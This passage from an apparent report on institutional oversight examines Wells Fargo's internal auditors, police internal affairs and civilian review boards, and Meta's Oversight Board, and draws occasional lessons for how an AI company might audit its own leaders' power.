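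The stock exchanges filled part of the gap. The listing rules that the New York Stock Exchange adopted after the scandals required each listed company to have an internal audit function, which it may outsource, though not to the firm that audits its accounts. The audit committee must oversee the function and meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq's rules from the same period required an independent audit committee but no internal audit function. Nasdaq proposed requiring one in 2013 but withdrew the proposal the same year, after companies objected to the cost. Many Nasdaq companies have internal auditors anyway, but their boards can shrink or close a department they created voluntarily.

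### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, the auditors reported directly to the board and reassured it. Under pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals, thousands of employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, moved customers' money without consent and falsified customers' personal details. The fullest account of the auditors' role is the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, ruled on its own charges against two of the auditors.

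Wells Fargo's internal auditors were formally well protected. David Julian, the chief auditor, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and regularly attended board meetings. He led a department of 1,100 people, according to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*. The department's charter required it to make sure that pay schemes encouraged proper behaviour.

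They also had plenty of information. In January 2013 the bank's head of investigations told audit staff that sales misconduct was his greatest concern and that he blamed much of it on sales goals. A report that August listed 822 cases in the retail bank in a single quarter. The *Los Angeles Times* published two articles on the subject that year. From 2014 to 2016 a committee of the bank's managers ranked sales conduct among its five highest risks in every report but one.

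Yet in 2014 the auditors examined telephone and online sales and left out the branches, where staff were opening the false accounts. They reviewed incentive pay that year without asking whether the sales goals were reasonable. In 2015 they planned an audit of account opening in branches, including sales practices. In October, Paul McLinko, the executive in charge of auditing the retail bank, approved removing sales practices from the audit. The OCC had criticised the bank's oversight of sales practices in June, and the bank had named McLinko one of the executives responsible for improving the audit work.

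The audit committee did not learn of the change. The reports it received for July 2015, November 2015 and February 2016 all said that the audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. Julian testified that he himself found out only in March 2016. A later report to the committee said that the audit had focused on account opening, without stating that sales practices had been left out.

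In other reports, Julian made things sound better than they were. In May 2015, shortly after Los Angeles sued the bank, he told directors that audits had found nothing systemic. That October, his department rated the management of sales practices as needing improvement but kept the rating to itself. The auditors first reported a poor rating to the board in May 2017, after the bank had scrapped the sales goals.

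The decision also describes how McLinko got too close to the business he audited. He told his team he wanted the retail bank's leaders to think of the auditors as partners, and he promised those leaders that the committee's reports would contain no surprises. Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's chief risk officer, edited a draft audit report, and her changes remained in the final version. An auditor could easily drift into this, since the IIA's own paper describes internal audit as a "trusted advisor and strategic partner". An OCC examiner testified that auditors may be partners of the company as a whole, but not of the division they are auditing.

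Julian also sat, without a vote, on a committee that recommended pay cuts for executives who managed risk badly. In 2016 the committee proposed reducing Russ Anderson's incentive pay by 4%, or $9,100. The OCC found no evidence that Julian had told the committee about five formal warnings from the regulator, a consultant's critical report or his own department's poor rating.

Julian and McLinko replied that the directors already knew about the misconduct, and that reporting it again would have obscured more useful information. The regulator rejected this argument because the problem had gone on for almost four years. Accepting it would leave the duty to report with very little force, since anyone could stay silent by assuming that someone else had spoken.

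Julian's better argument rests on an email that an OCC examiner wrote in May 2015. The examiner thought that management was the problem, that audit coverage was satisfactory, and that blaming the auditors gave management a "free ride". American Banker also reports that the OCC admitted in 2017 that it had been too slow to act, and Julian believes the agency pursued him to distract from its delay. The email is good evidence that the auditors were not the main culprits, but the examiner wrote it five months before McLinko cut sales practices from the branch audit. And in September 2016 Julian told a colleague that he did not think his department had tested for this kind of activity in the retail bank.

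The penalties rose as the case went on and then collapsed once it reached the federal courts:

| | First sought | Imposed, January 2025 | Final settlement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Russ Anderson | $5 million | $10 million | $0 |

The two auditors' settlements ended their appeals and came with personal cease-and-desist orders, according to OCC (2025). No federal appeals court ruled on the findings against them. The agency maintains that its cases were fully supported. Christopher McNeil, the retired administrative judge who heard the cases, said in American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* that the agency may have settled because it expected to lose on appeal.

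The outcome is an ambiguous warning to other auditors. Julian's penalty was less than 1% of the more than $12 million the bank paid him between 2012 and 2016, and the bank's insurance paid his lawyers. But he spent more than five years fighting the charges and says the bank pushed him into early retirement. An auditor deciding whether to raise an awkward subject would have to weigh the immediate displeasure of colleagues against the chance that he might be punished years later for staying silent.

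The auditors had the right to choose their subjects and left out the one that mattered most. The case against them did not depend on any executive having threatened them or cut their budget. An omission like this is harder to prevent than the removal of an inspector general, because there is no dismissal for anyone to notice. This one came to light because newspapers, a city attorney and a regulator were all looking at the bank. The audit committee could have used a simple safeguard, which was to compare the bank's list of highest risks with the audits completed and ask about the gaps.

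### Auditing without an agreed standard

A serious objection to using internal audit to study a company's power is that there are no agreed criteria for how much power is too much. The IIA defines assurance as a statement about an activity "when compared to established criteria". Cooper could compare WorldCom's ledgers with accounting rules, and Wells Fargo's auditors could have looked for customers' signatures. Nobody has established how large a share of the AI market one company should hold, or how much say its chief executive should have over an unreleased model. An auditor who reports that the company has too much power is therefore giving an opinion rather than assurance as the IIA defines it.

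The Wells Fargo case weakens this objection but does not refute it. No rule defined a reasonable sales goal, yet the OCC faulted the auditors for never testing whether the goals were reasonable. McLinko admitted that the auditors could have audited how the bank adjusted its goals when a branch was short of staff. Auditors can gather evidence on a question of strategy even if the final judgement is the board's.

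But the parties then spent years arguing over which standard applied to the auditors. Julian and McLinko said that only the IIA's professional standards applied. The regulator applied its own handbook and its stricter rules for large banks, and treated the IIA's standards as a minimum. So even in one of the most heavily regulated industries, an official with power over the bank had to decide what the auditors should have done. An auditor at a company without such a regulator would have to win that argument alone, against the people who run it.

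A board can avoid part of the difficulty by writing the criteria itself. It could require, for example, that all instructions to unreleased models go through a logged system and that a second person approve certain uses. Auditors could then sample the logs, look for gaps and test whether someone with the chief executive's access could bypass the system. This approach would work best for leaders' control over the models. It could also cover lobbying, where auditors could check whether the company tells legislators in private what it says in public. It would not work well for market position, where there may be no procedure to check.

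Whoever writes an audit's criteria largely determines its result. If a rule lets the chief executive approve exceptions, an audit can find perfect compliance and the company can announce it, even though the rule restrains nobody. The auditors could point out that the rule is weak, but they would again be offering an opinion.

The auditors could instead treat the question as advisory work, which needs no criteria because they would give advice without vouching for anything. But under the IIA's definitions, auditors agree on the nature and scope of advisory work with the people who will receive it. For research into the company's own power, those people would include the leaders under study, so the auditors could explore an open question but would lose much of their freedom to choose it.

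Under the IIA's Standards, auditors are meant to consider the public interest as well as the organisation's strategy and objectives, but the audit plan starts from the risks to those objectives. If the strategy is to build the most capable AI before anyone else, a growing lead looks like success, and the plan records losing that lead as the risk. Auditors could still list excessive power as a danger to the public, but they would need directors willing to see the company's main achievement as a problem.

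Even then, the board might not disclose the finding. WorldCom had to correct its accounts because investors were relying on them. A board that learns that its chief executive has too much control over the company's models may have no comparable duty to tell anyone.

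## Police internal affairs and civilian oversight

Internal auditors often have to find misconduct themselves, as Cynthia Cooper's team did at WorldCom. Police investigators usually start with a complainant and a written rule. Research into a company's power may have neither, so police inquiries should be easier. Yet American police departments uphold only a small share of the complaints they investigate. Many cities have involved civilians because residents doubt that officers can investigate other officers fairly.

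### The path of a complaint

Philadelphia's procedure, which the city's Citizens Police Oversight Commission describes in detail in *Audits of Complaints Against the Philadelphia Police Department* (2026), has the same main stages as those of other large departments. A resident's complaint goes to the department's Internal Affairs Division, where intake staff classify it by its most serious allegation. If the complaint alleges only verbal abuse or poor service, and the officer has had no similar complaint in the past two years, the officer's own superiors handle it by advising the officer. A police sergeant or lieutenant investigates other complaints.

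Investigators collect reports and body-camera footage and interview the complainant, witnesses and officers. Nobody records these interviews. Investigators prepare their questions in advance and type the answers as people speak, which makes it harder to think of follow-up questions. They are supposed to finish the investigation within 90 working days. They make a separate finding on each allegation, based on whether it is more likely than not to be true.

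Many departments use the same four findings. The table shows how often American departments reached each one in use-of-force complaints in 2002. The figures come from *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman 2006), a federal report on 798 agencies with at least 100 officers each.

| Finding | Meaning | Share of force complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained | The evidence shows misconduct | 8% |
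| Not sustained | The evidence cannot settle what happened | 34% |
| Unfounded | The incident did not happen | 25% |
| Exonerated | The incident happened, but the officer acted properly | 23% |

Most of the rest ended in some other way, for instance because the complainant withdrew.

In Philadelphia, a case ends if the investigator sustains no allegations. A sustained allegation leads either to training and counselling or to charges before the Police Board of Inquiry, whose three voting members hold a hearing and decide whether the officer is guilty. The officer can challenge the punishment before an independent arbitrator, whose decision is final. Complainants generally have fewer rights of appeal. Hickman reports that in 2003 only 37% of large city departments let citizens appeal in use-of-force cases.

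### Where the result can change

The label intake staff give a complaint affects how serious it looks to the public. *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations* (Ba, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023), a working paper, traces complaints from 2015 to 2020 through the systems in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. It also examines investigators' memos on nearly every Philadelphia case from 2017. The city's public data labelled more than a third of that year's allegations "departmental violations", which sounds like paperwork. But 36% of these allegations concerned possible breaches of the constitution, such as improper stops, searches and arrests, and another 18% concerned theft or other property offences.

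Philadelphia investigators sustained 4% of those constitutional allegations, compared with 74% of allegations that an officer had failed to do something. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in the evidence available. A missing report is easy to prove, but judging whether an officer had good reason to stop someone often depends on the officer's own account.

When an officer and a civilian contradict each other and there is no other evidence, the correct finding is "not sustained". The commission's first audit, of cases from 2022, describes investigators who chose "unfounded" instead. One man said an officer had hit him and used racial slurs. The officer had turned on the body camera only after the man was restrained, so the footage could not settle the matter, yet the investigator concluded that it had not happened. In another case, an anonymous complainant accused an officer of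 cheating on a promotion exam, and the investigator treated denials by the officer and his colleagues as proof of innocence. Such errors clear an officer when the question should stay open, but they don't change the number of sustained complaints.

The hearing board can also reject a finding by demanding more proof than the rules require. The board is supposed to use the same standard of proof as the investigators, but Ba and colleagues found that some members acquitted officers because there was "reasonable doubt", which is the test for a criminal conviction. In one case, security video showed an officer hitting a civilian in the mouth with a gun during an arrest. Internal affairs sustained the complaint, but the board acquitted the officer because its members were unsure that the blow was intentional.

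Many complaints fail because the complainant drops out. *Is It an Inside Job?* (Liederbach, Boyd and colleagues, 2007) examined the files of a Midwestern department that had sustained only 3 of 180 citizen complaints. In 27.2% of the unsuccessful cases, the complainant had retracted the allegation, could not be found or had stopped responding. In Philadelphia, complainants did not cooperate in 43% of the 2024 cases that the commission audited. Some may have known that their complaints were weak. But the department also required them to attend an in-person interview at an office in the northeast of the city, and inconvenience alone can make people drop valid complaints, even if every investigator is honest.

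Loyalty between colleagues is harder to detect, because an investigator who trusts a fellow officer may sincerely find that officer more believable. Ba and colleagues compared civilians' complaints in Philadelphia with a sample of 150 complaints from a separate channel used mainly by police staff. Investigators sustained 57.6% of the internal complaints and 16.2% of the civilians' complaints, so they were evidently willing to rule against officers, at least when the accusation came from inside the department. The gap could reflect loyalty, if investigators gave police witnesses too much credit, but it could also arise because supervisors can attach records to a complaint and choose to report only what they can prove.

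Commanders influence both the investigation and the punishment. *Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (Terrill and Ingram, 2015) found that the odds of a sustained finding were 39% lower when an officer's own commanders investigated than when internal affairs did. A commander who upholds a complaint may be admitting to poor supervision, and must keep working with the officer. The comparison allowed for differences between cities and for whether the allegation concerned force or discourtesy. But departments tend to send minor complaints to commanders, so differences between the cases could still explain part of the gap.

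The police chief usually makes the final decision on punishment. In the unnamed city that Mikdash examined in *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force* (2023), only the chief could suspend or dismiss an officer, and the chief could depart from the penalty guidelines. In New York, the police commissioner can reject an outside board's recommendation and overturn the verdict of a disciplinary trial.

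### What a sustained rate measures

Researchers have found low rates of sustained complaints in different cities and decades:

| Study | What it counted | Sustained |
|---|---|---|
| Liederbach and colleagues | 180 citizen complaints in one department | 1.7% |
| Hickman | 26,556 force complaints, 2002 | 8% |
| Terrill and Ingram | 5,563 allegations in eight cities, 2004–08 | 10.9% |
| Ba and colleagues | 46,717 allegations in New York, 2015–20 | 9.9% |
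| Ba and colleagues | 62,067 allegations in Chicago, 2015–20 | 11.6% |
| Ba and colleagues | 10,953 allegations in Philadelphia, 2015–20 | 13.5% |

A low rate of sustained complaints doesn't by itself prove that investigators protect their colleagues, because nobody knows what share of the complaints were true. People sometimes complain about conduct that was frightening but lawful. In other cases the officer may well have broken the rules, but without a camera or independent witness, a fair investigator would have to record "not sustained". An honest unit with poor evidence could therefore report the same 8% as a biased unit with good evidence.

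The rate also depends on which complaints go into the calculation. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints independently of the police. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board’s Investigations*, the board closed 8,801 complaints between January 2024 and June 2025 and found misconduct in 1,375. That is 16% of the closed complaints, but 40% of the 3,445 it investigated fully.

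Even a sustained finding may not mean that the complainant was right. Of the 357 Philadelphia cases from 2024 that the commission audited, 140, or 39%, ended with at least one sustained allegation. But in 43% of those 140 cases, the investigator sustained only an administrative violation, such as a paperwork or body-camera error, and none of the complainant's own allegations. That leaves about 80 cases, or 22% of the 357, in which investigators sustained something the complainant had alleged.

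Comparing departments can be just as misleading. Hickman found that city departments with a civilian review board sustained 6% of force complaints, while those without one sustained 11%. It looks as though the boards made departments more lenient. But departments with a board received 11.9 force complaints per 100 officers, against 6.6 elsewhere. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough number of sustained complaints per 100 officers:

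with a board: 11.9 × 0.06 ≈ 0.71

without a board: 6.6 × 0.11 ≈ 0.73

Departments with and without a civilian oversight board upheld almost the same number of complaints relative to their size. A board may encourage people to report incidents that are harder to prove, which lowers the percentage of complaints upheld even if the department is no more lenient. Boards are also more common in big cities, where both policing and complaints may differ. Most people who could complain never do. Hickman cites a national survey in which 75% of people on whom police had used force thought it excessive, but only about 10% had complained to the department.

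Investigators' findings are more revealing when they can be compared with independent evidence. Ba and colleagues point out that Philadelphia sustained no civil rights allegations between 2015 and 2020, although the department was operating under a court-supervised settlement of a lawsuit over racial bias in its stops. It is very unlikely that all of those allegations were groundless. Investigators may still have lacked proof in each case, because an officer can usually give a lawful reason for one stop, and bias becomes visible only across thousands of stops. A unit that handles complaints one at a time can therefore miss a pattern of bias even if it investigates each complaint properly. Research into a company's power faces the same difficulty, because each meeting with a legislator or instruction to a model may look proper on its own.

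### Outside investigators, reviewers and auditors

Civilian oversight takes three main forms. Some cities employ civilians to investigate complaints, some have a board review police investigators' decisions, and some appoint an auditor to check how well the whole system works. One body may combine these roles. Ba and colleagues found civilian bodies with a role in complaints at 69 of the 100 largest American police agencies. Of these, 46 could investigate independently, 42 could issue subpoenas and 40 could recommend discipline, but only 5 could impose it.

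New York has one of the strongest outside investigators of police. The Civilian Complaint Review Board began in 1953 as a committee of police officers. In 1993 the city made it independent and gave it subpoena power. Its investigators are now civilians. The mayor, the city council and other officials fill its 15 seats, and the police commissioner nominates only three members.

The board's weakness is that the department can ignore its findings. Of the misconduct findings the board sent the police between January 2024 and May 2025, the department reached an outcome on 1,929 that were not serious enough for formal charges. The comptroller found that the department closed 993 of these without any review. New York law requires disciplinary action to begin within 18 months of the incident, and for two years the department generally refused cases that arrived with less than 60 days left before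 that deadline.

The board was partly responsible, since it took an average of 476 days to complete the cases in which it found misconduct. Finished investigations waited about five months for a panel of board members to vote on them. Officials outside the board made the delays worse by leaving seats empty, including one for more than two years. The board was also short of money. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, complaints rose by 68% and authorised staff by only 21%. In fiscal year 2025 the board closed 1,479 complaints without investigating them, which it attributed to its budget.

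Results also changed with the police commissioner. Edward Caban imposed at least the recommended discipline in 22.9% of the less serious cases, and Jessica Tisch, who ended the 60-day rule in March 2025, did so in 77.8%. Almost all of this difference came from cases the department had refused to review. Without them, the rate was 90% under Caban and 96% under Tisch. The department usually followed the board's recommendations in the cases it reviewed, but the board could not make it review a case. The department did bring charges in 86.3% of the most serious cases.

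The best-known evidence on outside review comes from Terrill and Ingram's study of eight medium-to-large cities. They collected two years of complaints from each city and recorded who investigated each allegation. In Fort Wayne and Columbus, internal affairs worked alone. In St. Petersburg, Knoxville and Charlotte, the police investigated, and a citizen board could review final decisions or hear appeals. In Albuquerque, an independent office investigated serious allegations itself.

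The odds of a sustained finding were 78% higher in the three cities with citizen review than in the two where internal affairs worked alone, after adjusting for the type of allegation. Before that adjustment, the three cities sustained 18.6% of allegations and the other two 11.8%. Albuquerque's rate did not differ reliably from that of the cities without civilian oversight. One plausible explanation is that police investigators are more careful when they expect outsiders to read their decisions, even if they keep control of the case.

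But that conclusion rests on only three cities. St. Petersburg sustained 29.4% of allegations, and without it the combined rate for the other two falls to 13.5%. Those two were still more likely than Columbus to sustain an allegation after Terrill and Ingram controlled for the type of allegation and who investigated it. Charlotte, the largest city in the study, also had unusually few complaints for its size. If its staff screened out weak complaints before investigation, its sustained rate would rise even if the review board had no effect. Citizen review also made little difference to the gravest complaints, since the three cities sustained only 6 of 188 allegations of improper force.

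The Council on Criminal Justice notes that this result is the opposite of what the federal data show, and that civilian bodies vary so much that their effects are hard to compare. The federal figures group very different boards together, and only about a quarter of those boards could investigate independently and issue subpoenas. The eight-city study is more informative because it separates the forms of oversight, but its result needs testing in more places.

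Auditors look at the system as a whole. According to the California Department of Justice, Seattle's council established an early civilian auditor in 1991 to review the police department's completed investigations. Philadelphia's commission became an auditor partly because it could not investigate complaints, although the 2021 law that created it authorised it to. Axios' *Philly police oversight group hasn't investigated any complaints since it started* (2024) reported that it had not investigated one. Two years later the commission still could not investigate complaints, which it blamed on obstacles in the police contracting process.

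For its first audit, the commission read the final memos from 250 cases but not the files behind them. In July 2024 it began what it calls live audits. Internal affairs now sends it the full file, including interview notes and video, before closing a case, and the commission has 11 working days to recommend changes. The second audit covered 133 of these cases and 224 older ones.

The auditors found more problems when they had the full files. They identified allegations that investigators had failed to address in 22.5% of cases in the first audit and 45% in the live audits. In 20% of the live cases with footage, the video revealed possible violations that the investigation had not addressed. In 24%, the investigator's summary of the recordings was inaccurate, which an auditor who saw only the summary could not have caught. Access may not explain the whole increase, because the two audits covered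 different years and the auditors had gained experience in between.

Internal affairs accepted 66 of the commission's recommendations in full and 16 in part, and rejected 98. Some of the rejections were justified, because the auditors had misread a rule on how often investigators must try to contact complainants, as the commission itself reported. Of the rejected recommendations, 27 were about contacting witnesses. The commission also counted a rejection when an investigator explained a decision in reply but did not add the explanation to the memo. A sustained rate, the share of allegations upheld, could not have revealed these disagreements. They emerged because the auditors and investigators had to look at the same evidence and give reasons.

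This kind of audit would suit a company's research into its own power, because the outsider does not have to repeat the research. An outside reviewer inside an AI company could compare the raw data and early drafts with the published version and look for findings that had been left out. But the reviewer would depend on the company for the files. Philadelphia's commission, for example, does not receive internal investigations, which include corruption cases and some of the most serious allegations of force. An audit of files also cannot uncover a study that the company never began.

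### Whether investigations change conduct

Investigators may reach the right findings without improving officers' behaviour. Mikdash tested whether investigations changed behaviour, using emergency calls from a city of more than half a million people. Dispatchers there had to send the nearest officer, so officers under investigation could not avoid difficult calls. Mikdash compared officers' behaviour just before and just after a complaint, and compared investigated officers with those who faced no complaint. Neither arrests nor the use of force changed detectably, even when the department sustained the complaint or suspended the officer.

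The estimates rule out a fall of more than 25% in the use of force, but not a smaller one. The complaints were also an imperfect test. About three-quarters probably came from inside the department, often over matters such as neglect of duty, and only 1% of the sustained complaints concerned excessive force. The most common sanction was counselling, and being counselled for neglect of duty gives an officer no obvious reason to use less force.

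In *Strengthening police oversight*, Jordan and Kim (2025) studied Chicago, where complaints were assigned to supervising investigators almost at random. Some supervisors were better than others at obtaining the sworn statements needed to open an investigation, and officers whose cases went to these supervisors drew fewer new complaints in the first three months. An earlier version of the study, *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022), found that these officers also made more arrests before a scandal, so they were not simply avoiding the public. After the scandal, the effect on arrests reversed. Being under active investigation may therefore make officers more careful for a while, though nobody has shown that it reduces their use of force.

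Publishing the results may not change conduct either. In 2020 New York State repealed a law that had kept officers' disciplinary records secret. *This Is What Transparency Looks Like* (Nahra, 2025) compared trends in misconduct by New York City police before and after the repeal and found that the repeal had not reduced misconduct as promised. The pandemic and mass protests against the police happened in the same year, so the repeal's effect is hard to isolate. But the finding is plausible, because the repeal let the public read the records without giving anyone outside the department the power to discipline an officer.

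Oversight does not reliably increase public trust, though that is a common reason for introducing it. When Ba and colleagues showed New Yorkers accurate figures on complaints and discipline, average trust in the police fell from 2.86 to 2.72 on a four-point scale. In *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) gave 2,503 people scenarios in which a civilian board agreed or disagreed with a police chief about an officer's misconduct. The board did not generally make the police seem more legitimate, and disagreement could reduce trust in both the police and the board. An organisation that wants an overseer mainly to improve its reputation therefore has a reason to prefer one that agrees with it.

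## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove or restore a particular post, and Meta has promised to obey. On wider questions, such as what its rules should be, Meta only has to reply. The Board has more power than most American civilian police boards, few of which can discipline an officer themselves, but its power covers a narrower subject.

Facebook, now Meta, created a trust in October 2019 to fund the Board, which took its first cases in late 2020. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and signs contracts with its members.

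### Members, trustees and Meta

The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) provides for 11 to 40 members, who may serve up to three terms of three years. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other original members jointly with them. Since then the Board has selected new members itself, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Meta correctly tells the public that it can't fire Board members.

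Meta has much more control over the trustees. Under the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), Meta appoints between three and six individual trustees and names their chair, whose vote breaks ties. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. In the last six months of any term, Meta can direct a trustee to resign without giving a reason. It can also do this at the start of a renewed term, and a December 2025 amendment appears to have extended that period from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can now remove a trustee at will during 18 months of a renewed 36-month term, up from 12.

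The trust text that Meta (2020) published let the company take away the chair's title only if the chair had broken the rules of the role. Meta no longer needs such grounds, though a majority of the other trustees must agree.

The trustees may not interfere in cases, but they can reject the Board's candidates for membership and are among the managers who approve its budget. Meta can replace the people who control the Board's resources, although it cannot punish a member for an unwelcome ruling.

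Facebook used a Delaware purpose trust, which exists to carry out a stated aim rather than to hold property for named beneficiaries (Thomas, Duda and Maurer 2019). The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take its contributions back. If the trustees decide that the aim has become impossible, they and Meta together choose organisations that promote free expression to receive the remaining money. Unlike Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trust has no say in who runs Meta.

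The agreement does not oblige anyone to add money, except that Meta must cover certain insurance premiums if the trust runs short. The trustees can recommend more funding, but Meta decides "in its sole and absolute discretion". The trustees also need Meta's consent to amend the agreement, create another company or move money to a similar trust.

### What the Board can decide

A user who disagrees with Meta about a post has 15 days to apply to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members selects cases, normally within 90 days. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region most affected, reads the user's statement and Meta's explanation and can consult outside experts. The whole Board reviews the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing a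 case, or 30 if it is urgent.

Meta's duties depend on what the Board has issued:

| What the Board issues | Does it bind Meta? | Meta's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a post | Yes, unless obeying could break the law | 7 days to carry it out |
| Recommendation attached to a decision | No | 60 days to reply publicly |
| Policy advisory opinion | No | 60 days to reply publicly |

In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for example, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Meta had to remove the video. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether acting on them is feasible. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta sometimes reverses its decision after the Board selects a case, and the Board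 can then publish a short summary decision.

Meta's promise to obey the Board is voluntary, not required by statute. In the trust agreement, the company says only that it "intends to follow" the Board's decisions on content.

The Board cannot review private messages, WhatsApp, Facebook's marketplace and dating services, or decisions about intellectual property. Meta can also exclude a case if a ruling could expose it to criminal liability or action by a government. More importantly for research into a company's power, the Board has only the powers listed in its charter, which concern content, so it cannot open an inquiry into Meta's market share or lobbying. It also cannot issue an advisory opinion on its own initiative, because the opinion must arise from a case or a request by Meta.

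### The Trump case

The Board's best-known binding decision concerned Donald Trump. On 6 January 2021, while his supporters were attacking the US Capitol, Trump praised them in two posts. Facebook removed the posts and suspended him from Facebook and Instagram, first for 24 hours and then indefinitely. On 21 January it referred the suspension to the Board, which received more than 9,000 public comments.

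In May the Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not make it indefinite, because the company's rules contained no such penalty. It required Facebook to choose and justify a proportionate penalty within six months. Facebook chose two years, counted from January 2021, and restored the accounts in early 2023. Some critics thought the Board had avoided the hardest question. The Board replied, in effect, that a company should not apply a vague penalty and then leave others to define it.

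The Board also asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. It would not say, among other things, how the design of its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, or whether it had studied or planned to study the role of such design choices in the events of 6 January. Facebook said that some of the information was not reasonably required for the decision.

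Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, Meta must supply the post and its moderation history, but it may decline further requests for information that it considers unnecessary or technically unfeasible, or that raise legal, privacy or safety concerns. Some of these grounds are legitimate, since the file may contain users' private information. But Meta judges for itself whether they apply, and the Board has no subpoena power and cannot challenge a refusal in court.

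The Board recommended that Facebook investigate how its design and policies might have contributed to the false claims of election fraud and the violence that followed. Facebook had to respond to the recommendation but did not have to follow it. It replied that responsibility lay with the attackers and those who had encouraged them, and pointed to research on the 2020 election that it was already conducting with academics.

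### Cross-check

During the Trump case, the Board asked whether his accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook then mentioned *cross-check* for the first time, a programme that gave prominent accounts extra review before the company acted on their posts. Facebook had not mentioned the programme when it asked the Board how to treat political leaders who break its rules, although the programme covered many of them.

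The Board recommended that Facebook explain cross-check to the public and report its error rates. Facebook replied that the programme affected a small number of decisions and that tracking its errors was not feasible. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and had exempted some of them from enforcement altogether. In 2019 moderators were unable to remove nude images of a woman that the footballer Neymar had posted after she accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them.

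The Board publicly criticised Facebook for leaving cross-check out of its referral. The company conceded that referring to "a small number of decisions" could mislead, but said the number was small compared with the millions of decisions it made each day. The Board could not judge that description without knowing how many accounts were involved, which it learned from a newspaper.

Facebook then asked for an advisory opinion on cross-check, and the Board accepted the request in October 2021. It obtained briefings and data from the company, sought outside comments and invited Haugen to speak. In December 2022 it published an opinion with 32 recommendations. The Board found that the programme served business interests more than the human rights purposes Meta claimed for it. Reviewing a protected user's post took more than five days on average, and the post usually remained visible in the meantime.

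Meta had a serious defence. It told the Board that it attempted about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes:

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000.

A second check on posts by journalists, politicians and human rights groups can prevent some of the most harmful errors. The Board accepted this, and advised Meta to separate accounts that needed protection in the public interest from those that mattered to its business. It also asked Meta to limit the spread of seriously harmful posts while they awaited review.

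In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the recommendations fully or partly. It refused to label the protected accounts publicly, although labels would have let outsiders check who received special treatment. The opinion probably changed the programme more than a ruling on one post could have. But the process began because an employee leaked documents, and Meta could choose which advice to accept.

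Cross-check came up again in October 2026, four years after the Board's opinion on the programme. Shortly before the midterm elections, Meta had removed accounts of No Kings, an American protest movement opposed to Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) replied that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it remained unclear why the accounts were not in cross-check.

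The Board would find it even harder to discover a chief executive's private interventions. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, texted Elon Musk to offer to take down posts that were "doxxing or threatening" staff of DOGE, Musk's government cost-cutting team. Removing threats may have been correct under Meta's rules. The texts became public through a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI. The Board would have known of Zuckerberg's offer only if a user had appealed against a removal and Meta had chosen to mention the offer.

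### Recommendations and who counts them

The Board has issued more than 200 binding rulings, or about 40 a year. These cover a tiny fraction of Meta's decisions, so most of the Board's influence has to come through its recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the Board made over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. In 2024, for example, Meta changed how it labels AI-generated and altered content after criticism from the Board.

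Meta and the Board both track how Meta responds to the Board's recommendations. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) is the fourteenth of Meta's regular reports. The Board's own tracker distinguishes changes that published information confirms from changes that Meta merely reports. This distinction matters because outsiders can check a new sentence in the public rules, but they usually have to take Meta's word for a change to the instructions that moderators follow. The tracker also has a category for recommendations that Meta describes as work it was already doing.

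The percentage also gives every recommendation equal weight, so translating a policy into another language counts as much as limiting the privileges of celebrities. The Board could raise the percentage by recommending things Meta was likely to accept, and Meta could raise it by adopting the easiest recommendations first. Readers cannot tell from the figures whether either did so. The cross-check opinion is better evidence of influence, because its recommendations were specific and some were burdensome for Meta.

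### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Fortune (2025) notes that Zuckerberg had just replaced Meta's head of global policy with a Republican former White House official and put a close friend of Trump's on the company's board of directors.

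Meta could have asked the Board for an advisory opinion before making the change, but nothing in the charter or bylaws required it to. The change also altered the standard the Board applies, because the Board judges Meta's decisions against the company's own policies and values. If Meta permits an insult it used to ban, a post containing it no longer breaks the rule. The Board can still cite human rights norms, but it then has to argue against the written policy instead of enforcing it.

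The Board at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise fact-checking. In April 2025, after reviewing cases affected by the new rules, it criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights, and it urged the company to assess those effects. The rules had changed more than three months earlier, and Meta did not reverse the changes.

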